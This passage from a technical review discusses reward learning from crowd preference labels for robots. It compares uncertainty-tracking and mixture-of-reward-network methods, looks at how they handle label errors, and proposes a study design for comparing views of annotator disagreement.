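*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, from September 2026, compares five ways of tracking a reward network's uncertainty. With scripted answers, about 5–15% of them wrong, three of the methods learned significantly faster when they chose their own questions. But no method predicted the crowd labels from this collection well or gained from choosing its questions.

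The workers' written rules weaken the researchers' suggestion that the crowd held several preferences, which their method's single bell curve over the network's weights cannot represent. Mistakes alone could also explain much of the result. If people are wrong 25% of the time, even a perfect model of them would average a log-probability of −0.56 per answer, not far above the −0.69 from guessing. With 10% errors, it could reach −0.33.

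Yuan and colleagues had found that choosing which questions to ask did help. With 100 crowd answers, asking about pairs on which several reward models disagreed raised the policy's score from 47 to 64 in a maze and from 43 to 63 on a one-legged hopper. They tested only two tasks, with three runs each, and measured the robot's behaviour instead of how well the reward model predicted answers, so both findings can be right.

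#### Several reward networks inside one model

*PrefMoE*, from May 2026, attempts to handle conflicting crowd labels with four internal reward networks. For each trajectory, another network decides how much each of the four should count:

R(A) = g₁(A) · R₁(A) + g₂(A) · R₂(A) + g₃(A) · R₃(A) + g₄(A) · R₄(A)

The weights g add up to 1. During training, a penalty keeps the model from relying on the same network for every trajectory.

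The researchers used the Uni-RLHF labels for walking, running and mazes. For tasks with a robot arm, they used labels from ten annotators in an earlier study. The table compares the policies with those from a version of the model with only one reward network.

| Tasks | One network | Four networks |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Mazes | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm (success rate) | 73.4% | 74.6% |

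The gains on the first two rows are worthwhile, although the paper's text and table give different winners for one of the two mazes. With the total number of comparisons held fixed, the advantage on walking and running grew from negligible with ten annotators to substantial with 100. The researchers take this as a sign that the four networks capture different people's criteria.

However, the weights depend on the trajectory, not on who is judging it. A banana on the top shelf gets the same score for Ana and Ben. The model can therefore apply different standards to different kinds of clip, but it can't represent two people who disagree about the same clip. The extra networks also helped with random errors. When the researchers reversed a further 30% of the labels, the model kept 88% of its score, while the version with one network kept 74%, so better resistance to mistakes could explain much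 of the gain. The scores are also based on the benchmarks' own goals, so they don't measure whether people with other goals would have been happier with the result.

### Which views people have tested

The table shows whose answers some of the main studies of each view used.

| View | Annotators | Did they have different goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors | Five students for RIME; about 100 workers for Uni-RLHF | No, researchers set the goal |
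| Choose a compromise | Simulated annotators for MaxMin-RLHF | Yes, but researchers chose them |
| Separate types | 26 people for the Fetch robot; 18 in each of two studies using demonstrations | Yes, their own |
| Record uncertainty | People judging chatbot answers | Yes, but not about robots |
| Take the user as an input | Simulated users for VPL and P3L | Yes, but researchers chose them |

The third view therefore has some small-scale evidence from people who wanted different things from a robot, but the advantage of two types in the Fetch study was not statistically significant.

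### A fairer comparison

To compare the five views directly, a study would need people who are free to disagree. Researchers could tell them what is on each shelf and what the robot can do, but not which outcome to prefer. The clips would include unfinished jobs, different targets and different speeds. Everyone would judge some of the same pairs of clips, judge a few of them twice and give reasons, so researchers could estimate how much of the disagreement came from mistakes.

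A test with people should give each method the same amount of their time, not the same number of answers, because ranking six clips takes longer than comparing two. The researchers would then train a robot with each method and let new users spend a few minutes teaching it. Each user would watch two of the robots, without knowing which method had trained which, and choose the one they would rather have. This avoids scoring every robot against a goal the researchers picked.

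If people preferred one method's robot 60% of the time, such a study would need about 200 people giving one judgement each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Extra judgements from the same person would help less than judgements from new people, because one person's judgements would tend to agree.

A separate test would have pairs of people share one robot. Methods that learn separate rewards would need a rule for combining them, and the researchers would report both the average satisfaction and the satisfaction of the less satisfied person in each pair.

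The researchers could also give a randomly chosen half of the participants written instructions with a single goal and let the other half choose their own goals. A method that separates people's goals should have a larger advantage in the half that chose freely, while a method that helps only by resisting mistakes should do about as well in both halves.
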